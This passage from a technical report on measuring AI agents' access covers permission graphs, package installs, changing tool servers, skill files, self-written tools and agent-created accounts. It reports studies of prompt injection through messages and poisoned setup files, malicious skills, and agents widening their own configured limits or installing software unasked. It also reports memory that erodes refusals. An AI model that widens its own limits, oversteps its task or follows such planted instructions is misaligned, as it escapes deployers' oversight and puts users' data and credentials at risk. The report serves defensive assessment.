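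A related problem is easier to fix. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) uses "implicit privilege escalation" for cases where an agent uses valid permissions beyond the limit the user had in mind. In one example, the same tool permission lets the agent both list and delete files. Separate permissions for listing and deleting solve this, because the call that deletes a file is wrong by itself. More detailed permissions don't help with the bookings, because neither call is wrong by itself.

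*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* proposes a composition policy that specifies, for any two tools, whether to allow, deny or audit calling one after the other. The number of pairs grows quickly, and the 40 GitHub tools alone would need 1,600 decisions. The policy also doesn't account for what data passed between the calls. A rule against publishing after reading bookings would stop the disclosure, but it would also stop the agent from correcting a spelling mistake on the page after looking up a booking. Because the policy covers a single run, an agent that saved the bookings in its notes could publish them the next day.

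*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes several other systems that follow the data. IPIGuard has the agent plan a graph of its tool calls before it starts, then restricts it to that plan. This would suit a routine task, but the booking agent discovered halfway through that it needed somewhere to host the page, and a fixed plan would have stopped it. AgentArmor builds its graph from what the agent does as it runs and enforces policies on that graph, so it doesn't depend on a complete plan.

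Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two graphs that software consults before each call. The delegation graph records what authority is available, and the provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. The booking agent's delegation graph would show that it may publish, and its provenance graph would show that the text on the page came from customers' records. The 11 entries in the table come only from a delegation graph.

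*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) builds a graph of this sort while agents work. In its example, a user asks one agent to read a new text message. The message contains an instruction to have a second agent, which manages the phone's settings, uninstall the Slack app. The graph starts with an edge between the user and the message agent. When the message agent forwards the instruction, the graph gains the settings agent and an edge to it. Like Tymshare's compiler, the settings agent would use its own authority to carry out someone else's request. A check of the settings agent alone would show only that it is using a tool it is allowed to use. With the graph, the check can also take into account that the request came through an agent that had just read a stranger's message.

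Information can also pass between programs without either gaining a new permission. Bishop gives rules for this, one of which covers the case where one program can write to a file and another can read it. Suppose a reporting agent reads customers' records and saves a summary in a folder that the booking agent can open. The booking agent can then read customer data even though it has no edge to the database. A classification concerned with data should therefore include edges for shared files, messages and memory.

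### Software that computes permission graphs

A person can draw such a graph by hand for 11 entries, but not for a company with hundreds of agents. Several recent proposals would automate parts of the work, and each defines an edge in its own way.

In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), the edges are delegations. A user can delegate to an agent, which can delegate to further agents, and software follows the whole chain. An agent is authorised to use a resource only if a chain connects it to a user who may use that resource, and a deployer can attach conditions such as time limits to each link. Such a graph shows who is accountable, but it would have no edge for the forgotten cloud key, because nobody delegated it. It would correctly show that the agent has no authority to use the key, even though the key would still work. To find the key, a deployer must also search the agent's environment for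 credentials.

*VERA* (2026) computes what agents lose when someone withdraws a delegation. It finds everything reachable in the full graph, then everything reachable without the withdrawn edges, and takes the difference. For the booking agent, deleting the cloud key gives a difference of four entries. *VERA* assumes that one surviving path is enough to keep access, and its stated limitations include cases where an agent needs several permissions at once. For example, running code from the public registry requires permission both to download it and to run commands. If the company withdrew the download permission, a calculation with that assumption would keep the entry, because the path from running commands would remain.

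*SkillScope* (2026) works on a smaller scale, inside a single skill. It builds one graph from the skill's written instructions and another from each script they call, then joins them. It flags actions that seem inconsistent with the skill's declared purpose for further checks. This could supply the missing edges for an entry such as the booking agent's skill file, whose one line in the record doesn't show what its scripts do. However, the check for inconsistent actions depends on the declared purpose being specific, because a description such as "helps with publishing" leaves room for almost any action on the hosting account.

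## Counting the packages and tools the agent installs

The graph of the booking agent's reachable access has a single entry for running any code in the public registry. The entry is accurate, but it doesn't specify which code the agent will run, who wrote it or where it will end up. Each installation determines these details, usually within seconds and without anyone at the company looking.

### From a name to running code

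The agent starts with a package name, which may come from the model's memory, the project's documentation or a search. It passes the name to a package manager, the program that fetches packages. The package manager finds the name in the registry, picks a version and looks up the other packages that version depends on. It repeats this for each dependency until nothing is missing, which is how the booking agent's 3 choices became 14 packages. An install can add many more. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a 2019 finding that installing an average package from npm, the main JavaScript registry, means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

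Some packages run a script during installation. On npm, these scripts have the user's full privileges, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026). This is another case of ambient authority, because a script can read the developer's cloud key if the key is in the container. Only 2.2% of npm packages declare such scripts, so if the 14 packages were a random draw, there would be about a 73% chance that none of them had one. But a malicious package can also wait until a program first loads it, and turning off install scripts doesn't prevent that. *CHASE* (2026), a system for analysing Python packages, cites an earlier finding that 87.6% of malicious packages act either at installation or at first loading.

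The packages also stay in use after the task ends. The agent writes its 3 choices into the project's manifest, the file that lists what the project needs. The build server, which holds the company's release token, uses that list to install all 14 packages again. The finished page includes some of the packages, which then run in the hosting account and handle customers' bookings. One install command has therefore put other people's code in three places that hold different secrets.

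### Names that the model invents

Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker registers such a name so that the agent fetches malicious code. The usual baseline for how often models invent package names is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen and colleagues, who generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released by mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

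In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, collected 199,840 answers, and checked the package names against the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open-weight model did no worse than the others. But these models were only answering prompts, and an agent that can look up names in the registry may make fewer such errors.

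When an agent tries to install a package name that nobody has registered, it gets an error, but the attempt becomes dangerous once somebody registers the name. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 names invented by models had been registered within about six months. One of the 25 had carried malware, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious registration could affect users of several providers.

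Checking that a package name exists is a weak test. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 prompts to coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, the main Python registry, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. These packages install without an error.

### Names and sources in the project's own files

An attacker can also target agents without waiting for a model to invent a package name. Bagmar and Saraf planted attacks in the ordinary files of Python projects, such as the setup instructions, and asked agents to set the projects up. They ran each of twelve scenarios 10 to 30 times on each of nine pairings of a model with agent software, then checked what had been installed.

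Agents almost always caught obvious misspellings of package names. They caught fewer plausible variants, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core", and the coding tool Cursor installed such variants in 28 of 30 runs. Most agents rarely questioned where a package came from. When the documentation pointed to an unknown registry on the same machine, one pairing caught the attack in all 10 runs and no other caught it more than 3 times. In 270 runs, no pairing declined a version with a published security flaw.

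The software running the agent mattered as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the unknown local registry in 10 of 10 runs inside Claude Code, which pauses before it runs a command, and in 9 of 30 inside Copilot CLI, which doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern with an external registry, which it caught in 0 of 10 runs inside Claude Code and 10 of 10 inside Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf used one example for most types of attack, so the exact rates may not hold for other examples. Still, an assessor who records only the model's name omits a factor that affects what the agent will install.

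In a separate control, the project's code used Celery, a popular Python library, but its documentation named no package. All seven models identified the right package name every time. For well-known libraries, an agent seems more likely to install the wrong package because of a poisoned instruction than because it misremembers the name.

### Tool servers that change after approval

To connect a tool server, the agent's software starts a program or opens a connection to an address, then requests the server's list of tools, which the model can then call. An agent can find and connect a server during a task, as the booking agent did when it needed somewhere to store bookings.

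A tool server that runs on the agent's machine is usually installed as a package. If the package's version isn't fixed, the agent may run different code the next time the server starts. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined 2,660 configurations of coding agents and found that 409 of them (15.4%) either left the version of a tool-server package open or approved a broad class of commands in advance.

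An agent can use a remote server without installing anything, and the server's operator can change it at any time. Approval is tied to the server's name, so it still applies if the name later points to something else. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the protocol's public registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had published more than one. Just over half had changed their description, packages or network address. In 40.6% of the 8,900, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. About nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had reworded a description, which is often harmless. More seriously, 370 servers kept their name but moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but an agent that is already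 connected is not notified either way.

These figures probably understate the instability, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. A server can gain a tool, or change what a tool does, without the registry recording it. Among the servers that changed, at least half first did so on the day they were published. Servers also disappear, and when *Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned the internet for live tool servers in July 2026, the number it could confirm fell by 41.6% between two scans 72 hours apart.

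Kraishan's scanner searched the code of 14,353 servers for tool descriptions with hidden instructions to the model and found none, although it can't detect disguised ones. On this evidence, a deployer is much more likely to come across a server that has changed than one that is openly malicious.

### Skills from public registries

Installing a skill can be as simple as copying a folder to where the agent looks for skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) lists three places for malicious content in a skill: the scripts, the instructions, and the description, where it can make the agent more likely to pick the skill. A scanner that checks only code would miss anything malicious in the instructions or description. The instructions can also tell the agent to install packages or connect a server, so adding one skill can also add other software.

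Only a small share of available skills are confirmed malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills, or 0.16%. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 in a collection of about 150,000, and manual review confirmed 400 of them, roughly 0.27% of the collection. Both are minimum counts, since nobody reviewed the skills that the detectors passed. Of the 400, 262 were in three registries that claim to scan for malicious skills, so a registry's own checks are not enough to approve a skill.

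An agent doesn't choose what to install at random, and attackers try to place their skills where agents and developers will find them. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* describes a campaign that used about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or tool servers to get into public registries. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment in which explicit malicious instructions never got past strong defences, but the same payload succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time when hidden in documentation that the agent reused.

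### How often agents install software unasked

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the closest measurement in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They gave agents harmless tasks that offered chances to do more than the user had asked. One category of 25 scenarios covers overreach with packages. In one run of the benchmark, the overreach rate in this category was 20% for Claude Code, 7.2% for Gemini CLI, 4% for Codex CLI and 0% for OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. A single scenario can move a rate by up to 4 points. The researchers also designed the scenarios to tempt agents, so the rates don't show how often agents overreach in ordinary work.

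Studies of ordinary work count the packages that agents add to projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of code changes that agents had proposed to public projects. Only 345 of them (1.3%) added a new package to the manifest, for a total of 2,128 packages. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) used the same underlying dataset, but it covered more languages and used its own rules for spotting an addition. Its figures imply about 24,000 additions, roughly eleven times as many, which suggests that the method has a large effect on the count.

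Neither study can show whether the user wanted the package. Both also rely on manifests, so they miss packages that an agent installed in its own container to run a test and never recorded. Those installs matter just as much for an access classification, because their code ran in the same environment as the agent's credentials. A deployer who wants to count every install will have to use the package manager's logs.

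### What the booking agent's additions amount to

The 14 packages add nothing to the agent's reachable access, since the registry entry already covered them. But their maintainers, or anyone who takes over a maintainer's account, can now get code into the agent's container. If the cloud key is there, that code could reach the same 11 entries as the agent.

The tool server gives the agent new access. Its sixth tool can run any query, so one graph entry for that tool also covers the other five. Another company runs the server and sees the queries and their results, so the graph also needs an entry for sending data to that company, which brings the total to 13 entries.

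| | 14 packages | Six-tool server |
|---|---|---|
| New entries in the graph | 0 | 2 |
| Outsiders who gain a way in | Maintainers of 14 packages | The server's operator |
| Lines in a software inventory | 14 | 0, because it runs elsewhere |

A software inventory lists installed packages and their versions. It is worth keeping because when a registry reports a malicious release, the company can check within minutes whether any agent installed it. But the inventory would not show the cloud key that the packages could read or the customer records behind the server. The broader inventory in *AgentRiskBOM*, which also covers tools and credentials, comes closer to showing what the agent can access.

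### Controls on installation

| Control | What it prevents | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allowlist of packages and versions | Anything unlisted, including invented names and lookalikes | Someone reviews all 14 packages, not only the 3, and every update | Installed files differ from the ones the reviewer saw |
| Private mirror, the company's own copy of selected packages | Installs from registries that a project's files point to | A server to maintain, and delays when a package is missing | The install log names another source |
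| Waiting period for new releases | Malicious releases that somebody detects quickly | Security fixes arrive late | A warning names a version that had already passed the wait |
| Installation in a separate container without credentials | Install scripts that read keys | An extra step, and trouble with packages that need a key to install | The code tries unexpected connections when it runs later |
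| Approval of each install | Names and sources that the approver recognises as wrong | Interruptions, often for routine packages | The log shows instant approvals and no refusals |

A mirror helps only if it replaces the public registry. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios, the project needed a private package from a company registry, so the instructions told the agent to use that registry alongside the public one. Python's package manager checks both and takes the higher version. The attackers controlled the company registry and also used it to offer version 99 of a common testing tool, which the agents that followed the instructions installed. A company that sets up a mirror should therefore block the agent's connections to every other package source.

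Waiting before installing new releases helps protect against fast attacks. Bagmar and Saraf report that malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, were downloaded more than 119,000 times in under three hours in 2026. A company that waited a day would have installed none of them in those three hours. Waiting doesn't stop a lookalike package that has been in the registry for a year, and it can delay security fixes. Singla and colleagues found that 2.46% of the versions agents selected had known vulnerabilities, compared with 1.64% of those humans selected, and that a safe version was available in 87% of the agents' cases. A sensible exception would allow a new release without the wait when a public vulnerability database lists it as the fix. The publisher's description isn't enough, because an attacker can write that.

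A separate container protects the keys during installation, but the build server installs the same packages again from the manifest. Unless that server also installs them where they can't read its release token, the company has protected only one of the three places.

Approving each install leaves a similar gap, since the booking agent's developer would see 3 names but approve 14 packages. A project file can also add an extra registry that doesn't appear in the command. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a program that checks names, sources and versions before an install runs. It stopped 10 of the 11 attacks they had designed it for, and mistakenly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages. They tested it on those same attacks, and it doesn't cover install commands that name no package, so it works better as an aid to the approver than as a replacement. Written instructions to the agent are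 weaker still. Telling agents to watch for suspicious sources raised detection of a hidden registry from 0% to 93%, but they still installed the vulnerable version every time.

The controls that help the classification most are those that lower the access ceiling. An allowlist or a mirror can do that if something outside the agent enforces it. The agent's access then changes from any code in the public registry to the packages on a list, and that description stays true until somebody edits the list. A waiting period barely lowers the ceiling, because nearly every package eventually becomes available. If installs need a developer's approval, the ceiling includes any package a developer might approve.

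None of the five controls covers a remote tool server that changes after the agent connects. Kraishan recommends that the agent's software remember a server's host and alert the user if the host changes. Since the registry doesn't store tool definitions, the software should also save the list of tools and their descriptions at approval, compare it at each connection and ask for approval again if anything differs. Some of these requests will be needless, because many servers reword their descriptions. But the comparison would have caught a seventh tool on the booking agent's database server the first time the agent connected after the operator added it.

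## Counting the tools and instructions the agent writes for itself

The skill file is the only new entry in the booking agent's evening record that the agent created, so it isn't in any registry or install log.

Agents also extend themselves by writing scripts that they run again later, saving notes that future sessions load, editing their own settings, and starting other agents to share the work. The list of permissions people granted can stay the same throughout.

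### Ability and access

Most scripts an agent writes for itself change its ability, meaning what it can get done with the access it has, but not the access itself. Suppose the booking agent writes a script that finds unconfirmed bookings and drafts a reminder for each. It could already run the same query through the database server's sixth tool, so the script saves time but doesn't make any new data reachable. The graph of reachable access stays correct because it already assumes that the agent will manage to use every path open to it.

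The graph becomes inaccurate when the agent writes something that changes the paths. A settings file can determine which folders the agent may write to, and a script can start a web server that lets other computers connect to the container. If the agent saves a password in a shared note, anyone who reads the note can use the password. A second agent with the same permissions adds no access, but it might run under a broader identity or without the first agent's restrictions. Surapani and colleagues point out that once an agent has rewritten its own standing instructions or started sub-agents that nobody listed, the approved identity and scope no longer describe the running agent.

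### Settings the agent can edit

Frontier coding agents now write parts of their own configuration and of the software that runs them, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) measured what can happen as a result. Their agent software includes a configuration tool that saves changes without asking the user. A user once asked an agent to create a file in a folder the agent couldn't write to. The agent added the user's home directory to its own list of writable locations and created the file.

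The test used 12 requests that could lead the agent to widen one of its limits. Six named the change, and the other six asked only for a result, such as being able to call the agent from a laptop on the same wifi. Every request told the agent that it could change its settings. With no protection, the model GPT-5.6 Luna saved a wider limit in 25 of 72 runs. The user had named the change in 17 of those. The other 8 came from the 36 runs where the user had asked only for a result, so 8 in 36 is the better measure of unrequested access.

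Written prohibitions worked only against requests that used the same vocabulary. A rule that named the protected settings stopped every request that also named them, but had no effect on the others. A rule that described the forbidden effects stopped the requests that described those effects, but had no effect on requests that named the settings. A check inside the configuration tool did much better. This model and a smaller one tried to widen a limit in 65 of 167 runs combined, and the check refused every attempt. The study used only six wordings of each type of request, so the rates are rough.

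The check covers only that one tool, so an agent with a shell, which runs any command, can bypass it by rewriting the settings file directly. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) describes the same weakness in agent software generally, because settings often sit in ordinary files that any file-editing tool can change without confirmation or an audit trail. A limit belongs in an access ceiling only if the agent cannot write to the place that stores it. The check also lets an agent turn on its own shell, because Hossain and Mahmud count enabling a tool as a gain in ability. An access classification should count it as a gain in access, since the agent can then reach whatever the shell can reach.

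### From Voyager to agents that rewrite their own code

Agents have saved tools they wrote themselves since at least *Voyager* (2023), in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing small programs for tasks such as mining a diamond. The agent stored each program that passed a check in a library for later use. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that without the checking component, the agent discovered 73% fewer items. A different agent given the finished library could solve tasks it couldn't solve otherwise. *EvoSkill* (2026) traces today's skill files to this library.

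Voyager added programs but did not change the software that wrote them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, but it tests changes instead of proving them. The system starts with one agent that has a shell and a file editor. In each round, an agent studies its own test logs, proposes a feature and writes it into its code. The new version joins an archive if it can still edit code, and later rounds can build on any version in the archive.

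After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from public projects, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Through simple changes, the agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single string, and to try a problem several times and have a model pick the best answer. The underlying model stayed the same throughout. With a newer model, the original design scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%, so most of that difference came from the code around the model. The agents ran in isolated sandboxes, so their access stayed fixed while their ability grew.

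*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design so that the agent can also rewrite the procedure that generates its improvements.

That kind of evolution happens before anyone uses the agent. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that evolves during the task. It starts with only a shell, and after each step a short message prompts it to consider whether a new tool would help. For a bug involving a library-catalogue format, it wrote a tool to display the contents of files in that format. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the success rate on SWE-bench rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and in a smaller test the agent wrote about 3.3 tools per problem. With GPT-5-Nano, a much weaker model, the success rate fell from 44% to 14% because the model got stuck in loops.

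*What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which skills curated by people raised task completion by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves gave no measurable benefit. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents lose abilities as they adapt to new work. A deployer therefore can't assume that an agent with more skills is more capable, or that it can still do everything it did in its first assessment.

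### Whether agents stay safe as they accumulate experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared agents before and after several kinds of self-change. In the memory test, a coding agent worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and saved strategies from them. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised refusals to only 66.9%. This test used one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B.

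They also gave agents pairs of similar tasks, so that a tool written for the first might be reused in the second, where careless use would be a security risk. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. The "over 76%" in their introduction is the result for the worst model. About half of the failures came from an unsafe tool. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, which a review of each saved script by itself would have missed.

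The 2025 memory result came from one agent. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a change in the same direction in seven models on three safety tests, although the agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks. On a test of harmful requests to web-browsing agents, the share GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's share rose from 17% to 23%. A second experiment checked whether longer prompts were the cause by replacing the memories with neutral text of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38%, compared with 51% with its memories. Memories probably have this effect because they show an agent how to finish tasks but rarely when to decline them. When the researchers added records of refusals, the agents did less harm but also turned down harmless requests.

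Both studies test an agent with memories on harmful requests, which most deployers hope are rare. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked in *Practice Makes Unsafe* whether the harm can reach a later, innocent request. In their example, a user has an agent write a script that sends local settings files, which often hold passwords, to a team address, and save the script as the standard convention. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the project, and the agent sets up the leak again.

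Their benchmark has 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Blocks of malicious and harmless tasks alternate, and three harmless tasks follow in a new session. Between tasks, the software deletes everything except the skill library. All 21 combinations of an agent and a skill-writing method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. The average rate of harm there was 13.1%, and it fell to 1.5% when the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones. These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, who measured responses to harmful requests, because the final tasks here were harmless. The 1.5% is harder to reconcile with a side experiment on two of the combinations, which found 16.0% harm with no malicious tasks.

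These rates don't predict rates in ordinary use, because half the tasks before the new session were malicious, the researchers chose attack patterns that had already worked, and all four agents ran on the same model. The study is more useful for showing that harm can survive in an agent's skill folder. An agent can start each task with an empty conversation and a new container and still repeat an earlier mistake saved there.

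### What a test before deployment covers

A pre-deployment test covers the model with its starting tools, original settings and usually an empty memory. A month later, the deployer is running that model plus everything it has saved since. The test result describes the agent as tested, and the deployer has three ways to make it relevant to the current one.

One option is to freeze the agent's settings, skills and memory, so that whatever it writes during a task doesn't carry over to the next. This is easy to enforce if those files sit where the agent can't write. Surapani and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which software would compute a fingerprint of the agent's instructions, model, tools and memory and tie its credentials to that fingerprint. Any change would then stop the credentials from working. That suits settings and tool lists better than notes, which an agent may update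 many times a day. Freezing also preserves whatever is already in those files, so the deployer has to test the frozen state itself. In one of the two setups that Zhao and colleagues used, the memory never changed during the safety tests, yet the agents were still less safe than with no memory.

Another approach is to keep testing the agent's accumulated state. *DelegateEval* (2026) recommends comparing the versions before and after an update on independent tasks, with the measures fixed in advance. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that better performance is not evidence of safety, so the comparison needs safety tests too. But a company that tests monthly could pass an agent that becomes unsafe the next day. When Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's behaviour was stable until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By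 the next check, ten rounds later, its safety had collapsed.

The third is to reset the agent between tasks, as Xia and colleagues do when they discard each problem's tools. Every task then begins with the agent that the company tested. The agent has to rewrite its tools each time, but in their experiment that raised the average cost per problem only from $0.56 to $0.68 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A reset has to include the skill folder. It can't undo anything outside the container, so the booking page, the hosting account and the project's list of packages would remain.

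In some designs between these, the agent proposes changes and another program decides which ones last. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) keeps a new rule only after replays or trials support it. *TRUSS* (2026) has a separate agent run each new skill and checks from that run whether the skill works and is safe. Mao and colleagues built a filter that removes unsafe steps when the agent saves a skill and checks the skill's history again when a later task retrieves it. On one agent, the filter reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version reduced harm to 5.3% with almost no loss in completion.

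For a deployer who wants a classification to last, the best default seems to be resetting the agent and keeping the settings that limit it out of its reach. The deployer can then review the few skills worth keeping, since reviewing everything an agent writes in a month would be impractical.

### The booking agent's skill file

Suppose the skill file describes how to build the page, names the hosting account, and ends with "push to the main branch when finished". These instructions add nothing to the 13 entries in the agent's graph, because the push permission and the hosting account came from elsewhere. The file could still change someone's access, depending on what else it stores and who loads it.

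| What the file stores | For the booking agent | For another agent that loads it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for building the page | Faster work, same access | A new ability, using its own access |
| Where the deploy token is kept | No new access | A path that is easier to find, if it can already open that location |
| The deploy token itself | A spare copy that survives if someone deletes the original | New access to the hosting account |
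| "Push to the main branch when finished" | One day's habit becomes a standing instruction | A push with its own permission, if it has one |

If the file is in the agent's own folder, the next to read it will be the same agent in a later session. If it is in the repository, any colleague's agent that looks for skills there may load it. If that agent has broader permissions, it would use them to follow the booking agent's instructions, much as Tymshare's compiler used its own permissions to write to a file that a customer had named.

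The next session could go wrong even without any of this. A developer asks the agent to correct the opening hours and wants to see the result before it is published. The agent finds the skill and follows it to the last line, which publishes the change. The agent used only permissions that were already in the record, but in the first session a developer had just agreed to the push.

The skill file raised the agent's memory score to 3 under the method of Liu and colleagues, but a file containing only the page's colour scheme would have done the same, so the deployer still has to read it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) suggests questions to ask about anything an agent keeps, including who may use it, where it came from, whether anyone can undo its effects, and whether it is evidence or an instruction to act. The last line of the booking file is an instruction, and the company should delete it or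 replace it with a request for approval. The company should also check that the file does not contain the token, then load the file into a fresh session, ask for a small correction to the page, and see whether the agent stops before publishing.

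## Counting the accounts and API keys the agent creates

The hosting company issued the deploy token when the booking agent opened an account there, though the skill file might hold a copy. Unlike a package or a saved script, an account exists on somebody else's computers, so it survives a reset of the agent, and its credential works from anywhere.

### What a service asks for before it opens an account

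Online services ask new customers for some or all of five things: a working email address, a sign that the customer is human, proof of identity, a way to pay, and agreement to the terms. Most sign-up pages are designed for a person using a browser. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* describes an agent that tries to publish a website and gets stuck at a browser login, a dashboard, a token to copy and a multi-factor prompt. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque write for Cloudflare, which hosts websites, and give a commercial reason for removing these obstacles: an agent that gets stuck may choose another host.

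| What the service asks for | What an agent can do | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Open its own mailbox and follow the confirmation link | Nothing |
| Sign of a human | Solve a computing puzzle, where the service accepts one instead | Nothing on those services |
| Proof of identity | Sign up through a platform that vouches for its user | Signs in to the platform, perhaps weeks earlier |
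| Payment | Use a free plan, or a payment token with a spending limit | Adds a card once |
| Agreement to terms | Run a command that accepts them | Depends on the service and the tool's settings |

### Signing up through Stripe

Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe designed a protocol that lets an agent make its user a paying customer. Cloudflare (2026) announced it on 30 April as part of Stripe Projects, a command-line tool for adding outside services to a software project. A developer installs the tool, logs in to Stripe and starts a project. The agent can then carry on alone:

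1. The agent requests a catalogue of services and picks one that suits the task.
2. The agent tells Stripe's tool to add the service, and Stripe vouches to Cloudflare for the identity of the logged-in user.
3. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one. If it has one, Cloudflare asks the user to grant access to it.
4. For a paid service, Stripe includes a payment token in the request, so Cloudflare can bill the user without the agent handling a card number.
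5. Cloudflare returns an API token, which Stripe's tool stores where the agent can use it.

The third step matters most for an access classification. A new account contains only what the agent puts there, but an existing account may already hold the company's main website, and what the agent can do to it depends on the permissions the user grants on the login page. An assessor who reads "Cloudflare account, via Stripe" in the record can't tell whether the account was new or already existed.

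Cloudflare says people must accept its terms of service. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four actions that still need a person: logging in to Stripe, accepting terms, setting up billing and deciding whether to merge code. A person can do most of these before the agent needs an account. Stripe advises developers who want to avoid browser pop-ups to sign in, link their accounts and add a payment method before the agent's session starts. It also documents an option that accepts providers' terms without a prompt, and it instructs agents not to tell users to sign up manually for services in the catalogue. With this setup, the agent could open an account with a new provider without anyone seeing a request.

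Stripe limits spending to $100 a month per provider by default, according to Cloudflare. Kernel, one of the providers, tells its customers that the default is often $50, so a deployer should check the actual figure. The limit applies to each provider separately, and the catalogue has more than 60, so at $100 each, one login could in theory lead to more than $6,000 of charges a month. The limit also doesn't restrict what the agent can access, since an agent can store customers' records in a database on a free plan.

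A spending limit also doesn't prevent a wrong purchase that costs less than the limit. InfoQ quotes a commenter who noticed that in Cloudflare's demonstration video, the user asked for the domain superseal.club and the agent took superseal.cc.

Stripe's tool stores an encrypted copy of the new credentials in the project folder, another with Stripe, and a plain-text copy in a settings file for the project. Only the developer's user account on the computer can read that file, but an agent running under that account can read it too, which is another case of ambient authority. Banna, in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, says that agents work in a development environment by default. This should keep them away from the live product's credentials, but only if somebody has created separate environments.

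Deleting the plain-text file doesn't end the access, because Stripe's tool can fetch the credentials from Stripe again. Removing a service with the tool shuts down the resource at the provider but leaves the old credentials in the local files. A search of those files for keys would therefore find some that no longer work and miss others that the agent could get back with one command.

InfoQ reported in May 2026 that AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud had no equivalent. AWS has since introduced a partial one. Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) describes a sign-up that accepts an existing Google, GitHub or Apple login and usually doesn't require a card. A person still signs in, but the agent takes over soon afterwards. An AWS employee who tried it pasted a block of text into his coding agent, which logged itself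 in, then created a function, a database table and a public address and connected them, without him writing a permission rule. Help Net Security advises reviewers of such accounts to check the permissions rather than assume that a person chose them.

### Accounts that last an hour

On 19 June 2026, Cloudflare (2026) introduced accounts that an agent can open without a user. When an agent tries to publish a site without being logged in, Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool, displays a message suggesting that the command be run again with the "--temporary" option. Neither the developer nor the model needs to know about this option beforehand, because the message mentions it. An assessor who reviewed the agent's instructions and skills would find nothing about opening accounts.

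When the agent reruns the command, Wrangler solves a puzzle in place of a human check. The example in Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* requires 8,000 × 2,000 = 16 million hashes (short fingerprints of data), each based on the one before. An ordinary computer can probably calculate these in under a minute. Opening thousands of accounts would take much more computing, and Cloudflare also limits how often anyone can create them, but solving the puzzle doesn't show that a person is involved.

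Cloudflare then creates the account and gives Wrangler a token and a claim link. The site goes live at once, and the agent can keep updating it. To keep the site, a person has to open the link, sign in to Cloudflare and finish the claim within 60 minutes. Otherwise Cloudflare deletes the account and everything in it. After a claim, Wrangler needs a normal login before it can publish there again.

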